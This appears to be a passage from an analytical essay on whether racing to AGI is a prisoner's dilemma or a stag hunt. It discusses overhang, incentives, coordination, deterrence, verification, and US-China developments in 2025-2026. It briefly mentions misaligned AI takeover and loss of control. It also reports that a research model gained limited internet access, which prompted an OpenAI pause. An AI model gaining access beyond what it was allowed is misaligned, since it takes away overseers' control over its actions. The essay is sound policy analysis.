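Slowing down might also improve safety less than it appears to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Grace's essay that a slowdown can create an "overhang". Chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back from using them fully, so AI can advance much faster once the slowdown ends. Suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years. After a four-year pause on larger training runs, the first company to resume could use four times as much computing power for the same money, not counting gains from better algorithms. Shah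 thought this would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. People would have had more time to prepare, but less experience with systems just below the dangerous level.

This is a good objection to a pause that restricts only the largest training runs and then ends suddenly. It applies less to some measures in Grace's essay, such as limiting chip production or moving researchers to other work, because these also slow the improvements that would otherwise accumulate. A pause that ended in stages could also avoid much of the jump, if its members kept to the stages.

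The objection is also weaker when only one side slows down. A rival who keeps racing uses new chips and algorithms as they arrive, so the most advanced systems keep improving and few unused advances build up. Shah's second reason for doubting slowdowns then matters more. Like Alexander, he expected them to restrain mainly the developers who care about safety.

### Whether the rival will race regardless

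The argument so far has assumed that the rival's decision is fixed, or at least independent of one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They don't think any real opponent is certain to race no matter what, so they take no position on what to do about one. If a country races because it expects a rival to, it may convince the rival that an agreement is hopeless, or that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated, and so cause the race it expected.

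The case that no AGI race between countries had begun by 2025 rested on low government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between leading laboratories and countries, and the number of frontier models with openly available weights. Some of these conditions could change quickly. They are also evidence about governments, so AI companies could still be going as fast as they can.

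Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because haste is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not bring lasting dominance and the loser might steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But on these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the opponent races. A country that could not influence its opponent should therefore race if it saw even a slight chance that the opponent would. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that extinction may be much worse than defeat, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

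Influence over the opponent changes the result considerably. Suppose that in Grace's 50% game, Bob will certainly build if Alice does. Alice then expects −6 from building, so passing is better as long as it leaves less than a 60% chance that Bob builds anyway. Without any influence, the limit was 20%.

A rival who sees a competitor stop might instead become more likely to race, because the lead now seems within reach. If Bob is 50% likely to build when Alice builds, and certain to build when she passes, she expects −3.5 from building and −10 from passing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint makes an opponent substantially less likely to race, but they support this mainly by reasoning about incentives. A country that stops without knowing how its rival will respond is taking a large risk.

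## Whose incentives count, and whether the players can agree to stop

The games so far treat each side as a single player. In practice companies build AI, and a few people at each company make the decisions. Grace observed in her op-ed for Time that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft. She thought talk of an arms race helps researchers and investors treat pursuing their own interests as a necessity, and that everyone else should be wary of letting them decide.

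### When the risk falls mostly on other people

Grace had set out the reasoning a year earlier in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), of which she is the main author. People could have an incentive to deploy an AI system that they knew could wipe out humanity, because they would get the benefit while most of the harm would fall on others. And if other people will take the same risk anyway, one person's restraint prevents very little of the harm.

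In one of Grace's examples, a person can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The person is troubled by the belief that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, but a single legal case adds so little to the problem that they choose the AI to save money. In another, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. This person values humanity's future highly, but not ten times as much as their career. Even if they did, a 1% risk to that future would matter to them only as much as a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would be a greater loss.

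Grace expects such cases to be common if AI is dangerous. The harm may come decades after the decision, and people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. A mining company could profit for years from an AI system that pursues coal aggressively before the system gained enough control to mine destructively.

The same thing can happen when the catastrophe would come soon and kill the person who caused it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching an AI system carries a 2% chance of killing everyone. A founder would accept a risk of up to 10% to launch first. An ordinary citizen, who would get only somewhat better products, would accept up to 0.5%. The launch is therefore worth the risk to the founder but not to the citizen. Suppose also that a rival company is 90% likely to launch an equally dangerous system if the founder doesn't. The founder would then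 lower the risk only from 2% to 1.8% by holding back, whereas a government that could stop both companies would remove all of it.

Two founders with these preferences would not want an agreement to stop if the risk were below about 5%, because both would do better by racing than by both holding back. This assumes that each has an even chance of launching first and that the loser merely misses the prize. Between about 5% and 10%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10%, in a stag hunt. Governments that acted for ordinary citizens would be in a stag hunt at any risk above 0.5%.

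This supports Grace's view that society should not defer to the people who are racing, since a founder may have reasons to race that no one else shares. But it also limits her claim that going slowly might be the best selfish move. That claim is more plausible for a country than for a founder, who may understand the danger and still gain by going fast. Better information will not stop such a founder unless it greatly raises their estimate of the risk, but a law that also applies to their rival might stop them.

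### Coordination without treaties

In her 2022 essay, Grace argues that people coordinate all the time without a treaty or a world government. For example, almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they think those clothes look better than modern ones, because it would be strange. Norms about acceptable speech spread because people fear punishment for breaking them, and sometimes for failing to punish others who do. Countries can also adopt similar rules separately because they have similar interests, and Grace thinks every rational government should worry about losing power to AI systems whose goals nobody can verify.

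She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though doing so could make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a man who edited babies' genes.

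The norm about clothes fits AI less well than the DNA moratorium does. It is stable partly because nobody gains much by breaking it, while a developer who ignored a stigma against dangerous AI could become very rich. A stigma might work better on the researchers that developer needs to hire. In the DNA case, a fairly small group of experts could see the danger and act on it, but there was no industry around them like today's AI industry. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

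Human genetic modification is probably Grace's best example, since countries held back from something useful without any explicit agreement. However, its benefits would take a generation to arrive, so a country that waits five years loses little. People who want to race believe that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive. Grace's list is good evidence against the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, but it includes no case where people held back while believing that such a short lead could be decisive.

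Grace doesn't think a slowdown requires convincing everybody. In 2022 she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent one, though she said she had little evidence for this. Her post *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) narrows the list to Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. All four are building AI and say it poses a huge risk. She asks whether a pause would really fail if they discussed it and decided they wanted one, and whether such capable people couldn't work out how to verify it. She also asks whether the problem with involving China's leader is that none of them can contact him.

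Grace asks questions here rather than proposing a plan, and some of them have answers. The four may not want a pause if their preferences are like those of the founders above. Amodei's 25% estimate is well above the 10% at which those founders would be in a stag hunt, but he may value winning more than they do. A pause by four companies would also give the lead to whichever company stayed out, which was Alexander's worry. Competition law may also keep rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a government could fix that more easily than they could. These obstacles don't show that a serious attempt would fail.

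### The temptation to break out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that an agreement between countries would not last. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break the agreement by starting a secret crash programme, and would fear that others were about to do the same.

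He compares this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up many weapons but kept thousands, so neither could have disarmed the other by cheating and building more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few would dominate. He thinks a ban on superintelligence resembles the second kind of agreement. He would prefer democracies to gain a lead of perhaps two years and then offer their rivals a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs.

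Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept his assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control should be hardest. A rival that saw such a project coming would have reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt.

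The possibility of attack is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's alternative, because a rival has the most to fear from the two-year lead he recommends. He acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous and that victory in a close race would probably be pyrrhic.

However, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on that likelihood. A country that cheats is building alone, so if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, cheating is worthwhile only if the country puts the risk below the 10% crossover. A secret crash programme is probably also riskier than an open, slower one, so cheating is less attractive than it would be at the average estimate of risk.

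Aschenbrenner's other reason, the fear that the rival will cheat, still applies even when the risk is high. In a stag hunt, a player who would gain nothing by cheating a cooperative partner may still cheat for fear that the partner will.

### Deterrence without a second strike

Hunter Ash raised a different problem in 2026, in a post that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length. Nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without using them. A country that is attacked can still hit back with its own missiles, so nobody attacks. In the view of people who fear AGI, Ash argues, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that has kept its promise not to build AGI has nothing to retaliate with when it discovers that its rival has built one, and it cannot develop its own in time.

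The reply argues that the nuclear standoff is itself a stag hunt. In the post's example, a country that strikes first loses 2 because of the retaliation, so it prefers peace as long as it trusts the other side. If it expects an attack anyway, striking first reduces its loss from 5 to 4 by destroying some of the enemy's weapons. AI development can have the same structure, except that the danger to the builder comes from its own system rather than from enemy missiles.

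Ash still has a point, because a country that launches a nuclear attack on another nuclear power can be almost certain of retaliation, while a country that builds AGI faces only some chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, the expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if catastrophe were certain. The reply therefore works for players who think that the risk is substantial or that doom is far worse than winning is good. Ash says he is as far from holding either view as anyone could be.

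The losing country would also still have its nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on an adversary that could retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that ability by finding submarines, sabotaging launch sites with tiny drones and building huge numbers of missile defences. Lalwani and Winter-Levy grant that AI could improve targeting, but think physics and countermeasures would limit the gains. If they are right, coming second in AI is much less bad than Ash supposes, so there is less reason to race.

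A third possibility is to deter countries from building AGI, rather than from using it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems about to endanger their survival. This would give a country that refrains from building AGI a way to respond to another country's project, provided it finds the project in time. Sabotage could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman worry that a state might gamble on a limited attack, perhaps a cyberattack, believing the conflict would stay small.

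### Checking that the other side has stopped

Both objections make it important to know what the rival is doing. In a stag hunt, the hard part of a treaty is verification and assurance because, as the reply to Ash points out, the treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply.

The thresholds for building against an uncertain rival also show how much assurance an agreement must give. In Grace's 50% game, Alice must be at least 80% sure that Bob will hold back. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad for her as a defeat, she needs to be only 8% sure, or about 35% sure when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Even rather poor inspections could therefore sustain an agreement between players who regard extinction as far worse than losing.

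In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, inspections help only if countries caught cheating are penalized. In the RAND example where a country gains 10 by accelerating alone, if inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be more than 20 to deter it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has historically worked when inspectors could easily tell the banned activity from civilian activity, and when the banned activity was not part of the wider economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, which seems optimistic. Companies train commercial models on the same kinds of chips in the same kinds of data centres, so inspectors might have to identify a forbidden project mainly by its size, and better algorithms reduce the size required.

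Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is gloomier in a passage that Grace quotes in her 2022 essay. He expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. An agreement among the leaders would only postpone the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely. Grace accepts that huge efforts might buy only a couple of years, but thinks this could be worth a lot, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as opinion about Covid did in February 2020.

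### The record of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and *Please don't win the AI race* quotes the president declaring that America is going to win. In January 2026, according to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". These statements are evidence of what American leaders are doing, and perhaps of what they believe, but they don't show that racing to AGI serves American interests. Similarly, the fact that the players in Grace's example are playing chess doesn't show that the prizes are for chess. Military uses of existing AI may well be an ordinary arms race, since a better targeting system mostly endangers the enemy. The statements could also affect the game by making China more confident that the United States will build AGI.

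OpenAI has paused training twice. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses are modest evidence that a short stop can be in a leading developer's own interest, since a company that believed every day of delay to be ruinous would be unlikely to pause. They provide little evidence about a stop of a year or more, because OpenAI was dealing with problems in its own systems and resumed before its rivals had much time to benefit.

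The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Under a timetable that Reuters reported in December, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they include all four leaders in Grace's April post. So these leaders can agree to shared rules, at least when a president brings them together. But auditors cost a large AI company very little, and the companies could accept them whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. We would learn more about their incentives from a commitment to delay a profitable model.

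Talks between the United States and China have gone further than many sceptics of coordination would have predicted. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne,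 2026).

ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could reduce misunderstandings after an accident, but it would not show either country whether the other was secretly building AGI, which is the assurance a stag hunt requires.

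In 2022 Grace suggested that if only fear of China kept the United States from regulating AI, China could propose that both slow down. Xi has moved partway towards this. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The United States also tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the November meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports.

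Xi's position is weak evidence about China's incentives. A country that thinks AGI is dangerous would want coordination, but so would a country that is behind and wants the leading country to wait. Trump's reluctance is just as ambiguous, since a leading country would resist new limits if it were in an ordinary arms race or if it wrongly believed it was in one.

It is also unclear whether China is racing to AGI at all. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that it would make an extraordinary effort once its government understood the stakes. Chinese companies have since produced strong models, partly by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an unnamed US official, the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called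 it one factor among several. Distillation is a cheap way to stay close to the leader and does not require a national commitment to reaching AGI first. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on it, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than advocates of racing fear. That would change if the Chinese government funded the missing research itself.
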